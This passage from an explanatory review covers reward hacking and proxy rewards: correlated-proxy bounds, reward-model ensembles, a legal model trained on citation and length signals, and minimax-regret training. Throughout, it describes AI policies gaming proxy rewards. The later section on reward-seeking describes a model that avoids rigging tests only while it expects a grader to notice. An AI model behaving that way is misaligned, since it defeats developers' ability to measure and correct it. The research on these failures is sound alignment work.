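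They also measured the correlation between proxy and true reward across 30 episodes, first for an agent very early in training and then for the agent with the highest proxy reward. The correlation was usually lower for the trained agent but still clearly positive, even for some proxies that led to reward hacking. The proxies with the highest correlations caused no hacking, and negatively correlated ones caused the most.

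The average true reward can fall during training even if, under each policy, episodes with higher proxy reward still tend to have higher true reward. This correlation is measured across episodes from a single policy, whereas the fall is a change in the average from one policy to the next.

### A guarantee that depends on staying close

*Correlated Proxies* (Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan, 2024) defines reward hacking relative to a base policy, such as a model of typical human driving or a language model before reinforcement learning. A reward is a correlated proxy if it correlates positively with the true reward over the situations and actions that occur under the base policy. Reward hacking happens when a policy optimised for such a proxy earns less true reward than the base policy.

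The definition excludes rewards that never tracked the goal. It also excludes mediocre policies, so optimising a proxy with the wrong tradeoff could miss most of the possible improvement without counting as reward hacking. In the traffic example, Laidlaw and colleagues found that the proxy and true rewards were positively correlated under human-like driving, because higher speeds went with shorter commutes. Among Pan and colleagues' agents, it was the only proxy that correlated negatively with the true reward. Whether a proxy counts as correlated therefore depends on the behaviour that developers test it on.

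Laidlaw and colleagues then prove a lower limit on how much the true reward improves. If ρ is the correlation under the base policy, and improvements are measured in standard deviations under that policy,

true improvement ≥ [proxy improvement − √((1 − ρ²) × χ²)] / ρ

The chi-squared divergence, χ², measures how far the new policy has moved from the old one. It is the ratio of each outcome's new probability to its old one, averaged over the new policy's outcomes, minus 1.

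The limit follows from writing the standardised proxy as ρ times the standardised true reward plus √(1 − ρ²) times an error that has a variance of 1 and no correlation with the true reward. The error averages zero under the base policy, and by the Cauchy-Schwarz inequality no new policy can raise that average above √χ². The error can therefore account for at most √(1 − ρ²)√χ² of the proxy improvement. Subtracting this amount from the proxy improvement and dividing by ρ gives the formula.

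Selecting the top tenth of responses makes each of them ten times as likely as before, so χ² is 9. If ρ is 0.95, the formula gives a lower limit of 0.86 standard deviations on the improvement in the true score, compared with an expected improvement of 1.67 if the scores are normally distributed. Selecting the top 1% raises χ² to 99 and makes the lower limit negative, although the expected improvement under normal distributions is 2.53. The limit is lower because it covers every possible tail, including a power law.

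This suggests training on

proxy reward − λ√χ²

with λ equal to the proxy's standard deviation times √(1 − ρ²), so a weaker correlation calls for a larger penalty. The standard KL penalty in RLHF differs in two respects. It increases only with the logarithm of the probability ratio, so an outcome that has become 1,000 times as likely contributes 6.9 to the KL average but 1,000 to the chi-squared one. And it usually compares the policies' choices in each situation without considering which situations those choices lead to.

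In the glucose simulator, the proxy penalises insulin use, so the agent learns to give slightly less insulin at each step. Each dose looks normal, but the effects accumulate until the patient's glucose is far outside the healthy range. Laidlaw and colleagues therefore apply their penalty to the occupancy measure, which is how often the policy reaches each situation and takes each action there. For a chatbot that gives a single response, comparing occupancy measures is equivalent to comparing action probabilities.

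The table shows median true rewards over five training runs; higher is better. For the chatbot, a larger reward model served as the true reward. The gridworld is a small tomato-watering game in which the proxy also rewards the agent for standing in a spot that makes every plant look watered.

| Policy | Traffic (thousands) | Pandemic | Glucose (thousands) | Chatbot | Gridworld |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
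| Base policy | −2.28 | −12.26 | −72.6 | 16.37 | 5.86 |
| Proxy, no penalty | −57.38 | −29.57 | −599.0 | 9.16 | 2.35 |
| Proxy, KL penalty on actions | −1.33 | −12.20 | −73.4 | 16.81 | 6.33 |
| Proxy, chi-squared penalty on occupancy | −1.15 | −11.17 | −47.6 | 16.94 | 9.17 |
| True reward | −0.93 | −2.65 | −43.4 | not run | 8.54 |

Optimising any proxy without a penalty led to reward hacking, and almost any penalty prevented the most severe cases. The occupancy penalty made the most difference in the glucose task, where the KL penalty on actions produced no improvement over the base policy. For the chatbot, the gain from using chi-squared was small compared with the variation between runs.

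These results are somewhat optimistic because Laidlaw and colleagues report each method at the penalty strength that gave the highest true reward, which developers couldn't identify without measuring the true reward. In the pandemic simulator, even the penalised policies scored far below policies trained on the true reward. Staying close to the base policy prevents disasters, but it also rules out good policies that behave very differently.

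### Reward models that agree until developers use them

With a learned reward, developers don't know which proxy they have. A training procedure is underspecified if it can return many models that perform equally well on data like the training data but behave differently on other data (D'Amour, Heller and colleagues, 2020, *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning*). Arbitrary details, such as the random numbers used to initialise a network, then determine which model the developers get.

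One of their examples resembles the fungible weights described earlier. They built 1,000 linear scores that predict eye pressure from people's genes. Many genetic variants are so strongly correlated that researchers usually group them and use one variant from each group. The 1,000 scores differed only in which variants represented the groups. They were trained on data from British people and were about equally accurate for that population, but they differed much more in accuracy for people of other backgrounds. A score's accuracy for British people barely predicted its accuracy for the others, with a rank correlation of 0.135.

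Eisenstein and colleagues ran a similar test on reward models. They pretrained five copies of a language model that differed only in the random seed, which set the initial parameters and the sample of pretraining text. They then fine-tuned each copy five times on the same preference data, using different seeds, to produce 25 reward models. They repeated this for three model sizes and three tasks: summarising Reddit posts, answering users helpfully and writing factually consistent news summaries.

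On familiar data, the 25 models were almost equally accurate. At the largest size, their accuracy on the Reddit task averaged 71.4%, with a standard deviation of 0.8 points. But when two models with different pretraining seeds each chose the best of 16 responses, they disagreed more than half the time, on both the Reddit and helpfulness tasks and at every size.

Reward models with a different pretraining seed rated the chosen responses clearly lower than models with the same seed did, and the gap didn't disappear with larger models. Some of what each model rewarded was therefore peculiar to its own pretraining. Disagreement about the top choice is weaker evidence of this, since the best few of 16 responses may be almost equally good.

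Reinforcement learning increased the disagreement between the reward models. During training on the Reddit task, Eisenstein and colleagues repeatedly sampled five summaries for each post and compared how the reward models ranked them. The rank correlation between models fell as training continued, especially when the KL penalty was weak and the models had different pretraining seeds. The covariance rule predicts this effect, and here the policy itself generated the new responses that revealed the models' differences.

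### What ensembles fix and what they miss

If reward models make different mistakes, combining their scores should cancel some of the errors. Eisenstein and colleagues tested ensembles of five models. Each model can add an arbitrary constant to its rewards for each prompt, which would make a median or minimum across models meaningless. To prevent this, they added a small penalty during training that pulls the rewards for the two responses in each pair towards a sum of zero.

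Ensembles of reward models pretrained with different seeds worked best. On the Reddit task, a larger reward model scored summaries from best-of-n selection above the original model's summaries 85.3% of the time when the selection used a single reward model, 87.3% when it used an ensemble with a shared pretraining seed, and 90% when it used an ensemble with different ones. In reinforcement learning with a single reward model, that model's reward often kept rising after the larger model's score had started to fall. Among ensembles with different pretraining seeds, this happened only with those made up of the smallest models.

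The larger reward model was trained on the same preference data as the smaller ones, so it may have shared some of their mistakes. A separate language model that had not been trained on this data also rated the ensembles' results higher, but it detected more reward hacking than the larger reward model did.

Ensembles can't correct a mistake that all their members make. Eisenstein and colleagues found several:

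- **Lists:** About 8% of responses in the helpfulness data used a list format, whether labellers had preferred or rejected them. After training on the ensemble's reward, about half of the responses did.
- **Length and copying:** Reddit summaries became twice as long, and the longest sequence they shared with the original post doubled too. Preferred summaries in the training data were only slightly longer than rejected ones.
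- **Missing details:** News summaries trained for factual consistency became shorter and left out numbers. A summary that says less has fewer chances to be wrong.

Random differences between models mostly concern tradeoffs that the data didn't determine. But the data contains a slight preference for longer summaries, so every model learns it, and averaging preserves it. The lists are harder to explain because they were equally common among preferred and rejected responses.

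Banerjee, Saha and Gopalan (2025), in *Towards Reliable, Uncertainty-Aware Alignment*, measured disagreement in a setting closer to the linear examples. They trained one reward model on about 50,000 preference pairs, froze its internal features and fitted ten separate final layers on the same data. The ten rewards differed only in how they weighted the same 2,048 features. Across the preferred responses in a standard benchmark, the variance of the ten scores averaged more than 4, a standard deviation of about 2. In the Bradley-Terry model, a two-point lead raises the predicted preference for a response from 50% to 88%.

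The heads also differed in how far apart they scored the two responses in a pair, so constant offsets don't explain all of the disagreement. But heads that used different scales could differ this way and still rank every pair identically, and Banerjee and colleagues don't report how often the heads preferred different responses. Some disagreement may also come from the random starting weights, because the final layers trained for only half a pass through the data at a low learning rate.

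Banerjee and colleagues then made the KL penalty stronger for responses whose ten rewards differed. They trained the small language model GPT-2 80 times with this penalty and 80 times without it, using a larger reward model as the true reward. With the new penalty, 5% of the policies did worse than the starting model, compared with 29% of the others, but the average reward was about the same. The penalty would do little about the overlong summaries, because reward models that share a mistake give similar rewards.

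### A legal model that stopped answering

In *Better Call Reward*, Sahoo and Shenk (2026) give a recent example of a proxy that rewards signals nobody values for their own sake. They trained the open-weight language model Qwen3-8B on 16 kinds of yes-or-no legal question. The reward was a weighted score with three standardised signals: the number of citations (weight 1.0), the number of legal terms (0.7) and the length of the response (0.3). It did not depend on whether the answer was correct.

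During training, the average proxy reward climbed steadily from about −0.5 to 1.7. The true reward stayed close to zero. On 320 new questions, the model changed as follows:

| Measure | Before training | After training |
|---|---|---|
| Correct answers, all questions | 50.0% | 7.2% |
| Gave an answer in the required format | 90.0% | 10.9% |
| Correct when it gave an answer | 55.6% | 65.7% |
| Average citations | 0.06 | 0.61 |
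| Average length in words | 107 | 193 |

The true-reward curve stayed flat while the model stopped answering nine questions out of ten, so someone watching only that curve would have missed the collapse. A correct answer earned 1, a wrong one −1 and a missing one 0, so a model that guesses and a model that never answers both average zero. By this scoring, the figures in the table give an average reward of about 0.10 before training and 0.03 afterwards.

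The correlation between the proxy and true rewards stayed near zero throughout training, so by Laidlaw and colleagues' definition this reward was hardly a proxy in the first place. The study is therefore not an example of a good proxy breaking down under optimisation, but it does show how quickly training can make a policy favour worthless signals over a valued one. Accuracy on a smaller test set fell from 50% to 33% within the first tenth of training.

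The model may not have lost its ability to answer. When it did give an answer, it was right slightly more often, but it answered only about 35 times, and the 95% confidence interval for its accuracy runs from 49% to 79%. On the smaller test set, its accuracy when it answered fell.

The cause of the missing answers is also uncertain. Sahoo and Shenk limited each response to 256 tokens (words or pieces of words) and told the model to put its answer last. The reward kept increasing with length up to about 308 words, which is more than the limit allows, and by the second half of training responses averaged 250 tokens. The limit may therefore have cut off answers that the model would otherwise have given. Or the model may have learned not to commit itself to an answer. Testing it with a higher limit would help to separate the two explanations, but Sahoo and Shenk haven't yet done this, and they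 ran the training only once.

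## Ways to find and correct wrong tradeoffs

Ensembles and penalties for deviating from a base policy limit the damage from a wrong tradeoff, but they don't identify the right one. To find it, developers can change the data they collect, the questions they ask people or how they train the agent. They can also specify the tradeoff explicitly.

### Who judges which prompts

The UltraFeedback experiment varied the correlation between two qualities of a response. Preference data can also tie the kind of prompt to the standard that labellers apply. In HH-RLHF, labellers compared responses to ordinary requests by helpfulness, and responses to prompts meant to draw out harmful behaviour by harmlessness. The dataset therefore has no judgements of how helpful responses to harmful requests were. Developers who want to trade helpfulness against harmlessness need both judgements on the same kinds of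 prompt.

Kobalczyk and van der Schaar tested how much this gap matters, using an extended version of the dataset to which Siththaranjan and colleagues had added synthetic labels for the missing judgements. They built six training sets of 30,000 comparisons each, with half of each set judged by each objective. The share of comparisons in which the prompt type matched the objective ranged from 50%, where the two are unrelated, to 100%, as in the original dataset. The reward models were given the objective behind each label but not the prompt type.

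The researchers compared three designs. The base model takes the objective as an input alongside the text. The multihead model converts the text into features without using the objective, then scores those features with a separate output for each objective. The adversarial model adds a network trained to predict the objective from the features, while the rest of the model is trained to make those predictions fail. This pushes the model to discard information about the prompt type.

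The table shows accuracy on new comparisons where the prompt type and objective didn't match. The last column shows the adversarial model's accuracy where they did match.

| Matching share in training | Base | Multihead | Adversarial | Adversarial, matching comparisons |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 60.0% | 62.9% | 63.7% | 66.3% |
| 70% | 58.4% | 60.6% | 62.3% | 67.6% |
| 90% | 55.9% | 56.3% | 58.9% | 68.4% |
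| 100% | 54.9% | 53.8% | 53.5% | 68.4% |

A better design can make up for some missing data. With 90% matching, the adversarial model did about as well on mismatched comparisons as the base model did with 70%. But with 100% matching, all three models did little better than guessing, and the adversarial model did worst.

The failure at 100% comes from the data. The helpfulness output was trained only on ordinary requests, so the data doesn't include the choices a labeller focused on helpfulness would make when the request is harmful. Hiding the prompt type from the model doesn't supply those choices, and it may remove useful information, since dangerous instructions in a response both reveal the prompt type and matter for harmlessness.

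A small share of mismatched comparisons helped the adversarial model a lot. Raising the share from zero to 10%, or 3,000 comparisons, increased its accuracy by 5.4 points, and going from 10% to 50% added another 4.8. The base model gained only one point from the first 3,000.

Developers could easily miss the problem, because the validation data had the same share of matching comparisons as the training data. If that share were 100%, validation would include no mismatched comparisons, and the adversarial model would appear to be about 68% accurate.

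The method requires developers to know which objective each labeller had in mind. Kobalczyk and van der Schaar acknowledge that real users rarely reveal this, and suggest asking them for short explanations or inferring it from past interactions. They regard random assignment of prompts and responses to labellers as the best safeguard, because when people judge answers to their own questions, the effect of the question is hard to separate from the effect of the labeller's objective. Medical experts, for example, tend to ask technical questions and to like detailed answers, so their judgements don't show a model whether they prefer the detail because of the question or because of their own taste.

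Kobalczyk and van der Schaar also recommend generating pairs of responses that differ in one known feature. Such pairs are well suited to detecting when a proxy rewards a signal people don't value. If two responses differ only in length and people choose the longer one half the time, length deserves no credit. Conflict pairs are more informative for finding a tradeoff, but generating them requires a language model that can control both qualities at once.

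### Asking about what demonstrations missed

Developers who already have a flawed dataset can still choose what to ask next. The selection methods described earlier look for pairs that differ in ways the existing data cover poorly. *Asking Smarter Questions* (Merker, Walker and Bobu, 2026) addresses a different source of gaps, the teacher's limited attention. Someone showing a robot how to carry a mug of coffee may steer carefully around a laptop but pay little attention to how close the mug passes to a person. If the robot treats the whole demonstration as deliberate, it will learn the wrong weight for distance from people.

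Merker and colleagues' method first sorts features into those the person taught well, those the person neglected and those irrelevant to the task. This step comes from earlier work, which detects neglected features from the variance in the demonstrations and uses a language model to identify irrelevant ones. The robot then revises its belief about the weights. It keeps what it learned about the well-taught features, treats all weights on the neglected ones as equally plausible and assumes that irrelevant features have weights near zero. They call this revised belief an informed prior.

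Next, the robot shows the person two possible movements and asks which is better. It picks the pair whose answer should reduce its uncertainty the most. Because that uncertainty is now concentrated on the neglected features, the two movements tend to differ in those features. The robot can also explain which features were neglected and ask the person to focus on them.

In simulation, a robot arm carried a utensil near a stove or a cup of coffee near a laptop. Each scene had four features that mattered and four distracting objects. A simulated teacher gave ten demonstrations while neglecting one or two of the features that mattered, which made 20 combinations across the two scenes. Merker and colleagues averaged the true reward of the 20 test movements that the learned reward ranked highest.

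On average, the informed prior beat standard preference learning by 13.0% after five questions and 11.3% after ten. The largest gain was 30.8%, after four questions, when the teacher had neglected both the distance to a person and whether the utensil pointed at them. A version that corrected only the irrelevant features gained less, which suggests that much of the benefit came from discarding the misleading evidence about neglected ones. If the method wrongly classes a well-taught feature as neglected, the robot discards good information and starts from a worse position.

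When the teacher had neglected one feature, the explanations helped in the first few questions, but the reward then declined as the robot asked more. If a person considers only the robot's distance from people, the robot can learn from their answers that more distance is better, but not how close to the laptop it should go to gain that distance.

Merker and colleagues also limited the overall size of the weights, so as the weight on the neglected feature grew, the others had to shrink. With two neglected features, explanations made little difference, possibly because a person asked to consider two features still has to weigh them against each other.

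Merker and colleagues then tested the method on 12 people, using the coffee scene. Each person answered ten questions per task under all four combinations, with or without the informed prior and explanations. The prior and the explanations each significantly improved the learned reward, and each worked better alongside the other. Explanations also made the questions easier to answer. But participants didn't significantly prefer the versions with explanations, and one person was not "sure how much to prioritize" the named feature over the rest.

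These results are encouraging, but the test conditions were favourable. The researchers told participants which objectives to pursue and showed them three good movements, so the study measured how well people could convey an assigned objective rather than their own. The robot also received the correct list of neglected features. The study stopped at ten questions, so it can't show whether explanations eventually do harm with real people too.

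Answering questions was physically much easier than guiding the robot by hand. Participants rated the physical demand at 3.8 on average, compared with 31.7 among 12 people in an earlier study who gave corrective demonstrations. Overall workload was also lower, at 17.4 compared with 24.2, but that difference wasn't statistically significant.

### Training on cases that separate two goals

Better data and questions help when the reward is uncertain. But an agent can also learn the wrong goal from a correct reward, as the CoinRun agent did, because the training levels seldom distinguish that goal from the intended one. *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* (Abdel Sadek, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues, 2025) proposes a training method that seeks out levels that distinguish them.

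A level here is one configuration of the environment, such as a maze with the cheese in a particular place. A level is non-distinguishing if every policy that is best for the proxy goal is also best for the true goal. It is C-distinguishing if some policy that is best for the proxy falls more than C short of the best possible true return. This shortfall is the policy's regret:

regret = best possible true return on the level − the policy's true return

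The running example works the same way if we treat each set of available responses as a level. When the set is (1, 1), (2, 2) and (3, 3), choosing by X + 2Y gives the response with the highest true score, so the regret is zero. When the set is (5, 2), (4, 3) and (2, 5), it gives (2, 5), which has a true score of 9 when 12 was available, so the regret is 3. If one set in a hundred is like the second and the rest are like the first, the average regret is only 0.03. Training that maximises the average score therefore creates little pressure to correct the error, although the worst-case regret is still 3.

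Abdel Sadek and colleagues prove a general version of this. Suppose returns run from 0 to 1, and training stops at a policy whose average return is within ε of the best possible. If the share of distinguishing levels in training is at most ε, training could stop at a policy that pursues the proxy perfectly. That policy loses nothing on the non-distinguishing levels and at most 1 on each of the others, so its average loss is at most ε. If a share β of later levels is C-distinguishing, the same policy can lose more than βC. The theorem shows that ordinary training permits this outcome, but it doesn't give the outcome's probability.

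Their alternative is to minimise regret on the worst possible mix of levels. They prove that any policy within ε of the best by this measure has regret of at most ε on every later mix of the same levels. The proof relies on the agent observing which level it is in. Some policy then has zero regret on every level, so a policy within ε of the best can't have regret above ε on any of them. If the agent can't observe everything, the bound becomes ε plus the smallest worst-case regret that any policy can achieve.

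In practice, a second process, the adversary, chooses training levels on which the agent seems to have high regret. Abdel Sadek and colleagues tried two such methods. PLR⊥ stores high-regret levels and replays them, while ACCEL also makes small edits to them. They compared both with ordinary training on randomly drawn levels, in three maze games with these goals:

| Game | True goal | Proxy goal |
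|---|---|---|
| Cheese in the Corner | Reach the cheese | Reach the top left corner |
| Cheese on a Dish | Reach the cheese | Reach the dish |
| Keys and Chests | Open chests, using keys | Collect keys |

In Cheese in the Corner and Keys and Chests, ordinary training produced the right goal only when about 10% of levels distinguished that goal from the proxy. In Cheese on a Dish, about 1% was enough. The 2% that was enough for Langosco and colleagues in CoinRun is therefore not enough in every environment. In Cheese in the Corner, every regret-based method learned the right goal at 1%, and some learned it at lower percentages.

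Results depended heavily on how well the adversary could measure regret. When the adversary was given the highest possible return on each level, ACCEL was robust in all three games at every positive share tested, down to one level in 100,000. But the researchers had to calculate that return with a specialised algorithm that solves each maze, and developers won't have an equivalent for most real tasks.

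A more practical adversary estimates regret using the highest return the agent has achieved on the level. This works badly in Keys and Chests, because the distinguishing levels contain few chests and the agent rarely achieves a high return by chance. The highest achieved return therefore stays low, and the adversary underestimates regret on the levels where the agent has most to learn. With this estimate, ACCEL did worse than ordinary training.

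The adversary must also be able to find distinguishing levels. In the main experiments, ACCEL's edits never turned a non-distinguishing level into a distinguishing one, so ACCEL could only multiply those that random sampling had already produced. When edits could create distinguishing levels, ACCEL could prevent the agent from learning the wrong goal even if the original training set contained none. Developers need an environment flexible enough to separate the proxy from the goal, though they don't need to know the proxy in advance.

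Minimax regret can correct what an agent learns from a reward, but not the reward itself, so the most important requirement is that the reward is right in the rare levels. If developers mistakenly reward X + 2Y, the adversary will calculate regret from X + 2Y, and training will make the agent pursue the wrong tradeoff more reliably.

### More variety is not enough

More varied training may not always be safer. In Apollo Research's *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (2026), van der Weij and colleagues introduce a framework for measuring which training pressures make a trait more common. They predict that, for a fixed amount of computing power, more varied training favours strategies that work across many environments, such as seeking reward.

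An earlier forum post, *Physics of RL*, develops the idea with a toy model. In each environment, the model reasons about how to get reward with probability p and otherwise relies on skills specific to that environment. Its expected reward is

p × (reward when it seeks reward) + (1 − p) × (reward when it doesn't)

Suppose reward-seeking initially earns more, and what the model learns about it in one environment carries over to the others, while local skills carry over very little. If 10,000 training updates are spread evenly over 100 environments, each local skill gets only 100 of them, while a general habit of seeking reward can benefit from all 10,000. In the toy model, reward-seeking can therefore win even if it starts out very rare, but the rarer it is at first, the more environments this takes.

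The conclusion depends on those assumptions about transfer, and the post warns against taking the details too seriously. One commenter pointed out that arithmetic also transfers between tasks without being a form of reward-seeking. If useful general skills transfer as easily as reward-seeking, varied training might mostly produce those skills. A model can also earn high rewards without representing the idea of reward.

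*Trait Hitchhiking in LLM Post-Training* (2026) gives a more basic reason why variety might not help. It applies the Price equation, which in evolutionary biology links the change in a trait to its covariance with reproductive success. In a small simulation, reward depended only on an action's quality, but a separate trait was correlated with quality. The trait became more common when the correlation was positive and less common when it was negative. If no available action had the trait, its frequency couldn't change.

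By this account, adding environments reduces an unwanted trait only if they weaken or reverse the trait's correlation with reward. No new environment can do this when the trait is seeking the grader's approval. A capable agent that seeks whatever the grader rewards has no regret on any level, so an adversary that chooses levels to maximise regret cannot find one that exposes it.

Ordinary checks for cheating may also miss reward-seeking, which Meinke (2026), in *Alex Meinke's Shortform*, distinguishes from reward hacking. A reward-seeking model reasons about what will earn reward and acts on that reasoning. If it refrains from rigging a coding test because a grader might notice, it is seeking reward without hacking it, and its behaviour looks right for as long as it expects the grader to notice.

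The evidence on how often training produces such models is mixed. As described earlier, Højmark and colleagues found that later versions of o3 sided more with the grader. But when vigji (2026) tried to replicate the result in *Does RLVR make Olmo a reward seeker?*, the effect didn't appear in Olmo 3, an open model with published versions from before and after reinforcement learning on automatically checkable tasks. Neither comparison isolates the effect of varied training environments, so the prediction about variety is still largely untested in full-scale training.

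### Writing the tradeoff down

Developers who already know the tradeoff they want can state it directly instead of inferring it from correlated data. They can have people or models rate each signal separately, then combine the ratings with stated weights, as the Automobile Club did for cars. A score of 2X + Y keeps the right tradeoff even if the correlation between X and Y changes.

The statement has to specify the units. Suppose raters use only the top of the scale for truthfulness, so its standard deviation is 0.5, while instruction-following has a standard deviation of 1.5. Multiplying the raw truthfulness ratings by 2 and the raw instruction-following ratings by 1 is then equivalent to giving the standardised ratings weights of 1 and 1.5. The raw weights are correct if the developers meant that one rated point of truthfulness is worth two of instruction-following, but wrong if they meant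 that truthfulness should have twice the influence on the ranking.

People can agree on an order of importance more easily than on exact weights, and rank weights, which are computed from the order alone, often lose little value if the order is right. But a rule that truthfulness comes first can mean either that truthfulness gets more weight or that no gain in instruction-following ever justifies a loss of truthfulness. Under the second meaning, a response rated 5 for truthfulness and 1 for instruction-following beats one rated 4 and 5, although they score 11 and 13 under 2X + Y. A written order of priorities should specify which meaning applies.

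Developers face the same choice when they reward a model for meeting a list of criteria, known as a rubric. For example, a rubric with ten criteria, one of them critical, could weight them all equally or give the critical criterion a weight of 5 and the others a weight of 1.

| Response | Equal weights | Critical criterion weighted 5 |
|---|---|---|
| Fails only the critical criterion | 90% | 64% |
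| Fails two minor criteria | 80% | 86% |

The two versions rank the responses differently. They would still give the same rankings for most of a sample in which good responses met nearly all the criteria and bad ones met few. A trial on such a sample could find no difference between weighted and unweighted rubrics, even if a model trained on the unweighted one later learned to skip the critical criterion. A better trial would use responses that fail different criteria and repeat the comparison on the trained models' outputs.

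Stated weights also don't help if the signals are wrong or badly measured. Sahoo and Shenk's legal reward put explicit weights on signals nobody values for their own sake. And if a rater mistakes a confident tone for truthfulness, a weight of 2 on truthfulness doubles the reward for sounding confident.

Developers can check whether a trained model follows the stated tradeoff by making it choose between responses when the values conflict. As with labellers, two such choices could distinguish 2X + Y, equal weights and X + 2Y. In both, one response is a point more truthful than the other, but it is 1.5 points worse at following instructions in the first choice and 0.75 points worse in the second.

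| Objective | Loses 1.5 points of instruction-following | Loses 0.75 points |
|---|---|---|
| 2X + Y | Chooses the more truthful response | Chooses the more truthful response |
| Equal weights | Chooses the other response | Chooses the more truthful response |
| X + 2Y | Chooses the other response | Chooses the other response |

Real requests don't come with exact differences in points, so developers would need many choices and ratings they trust. They would also need to vary the subject, because a model might give up a lot of instruction-following to be accurate about medicine but very little to be accurate about a film plot. No single pair of weights would describe that model, and the developers would have to decide whether they wanted the same tradeoff for every subject.
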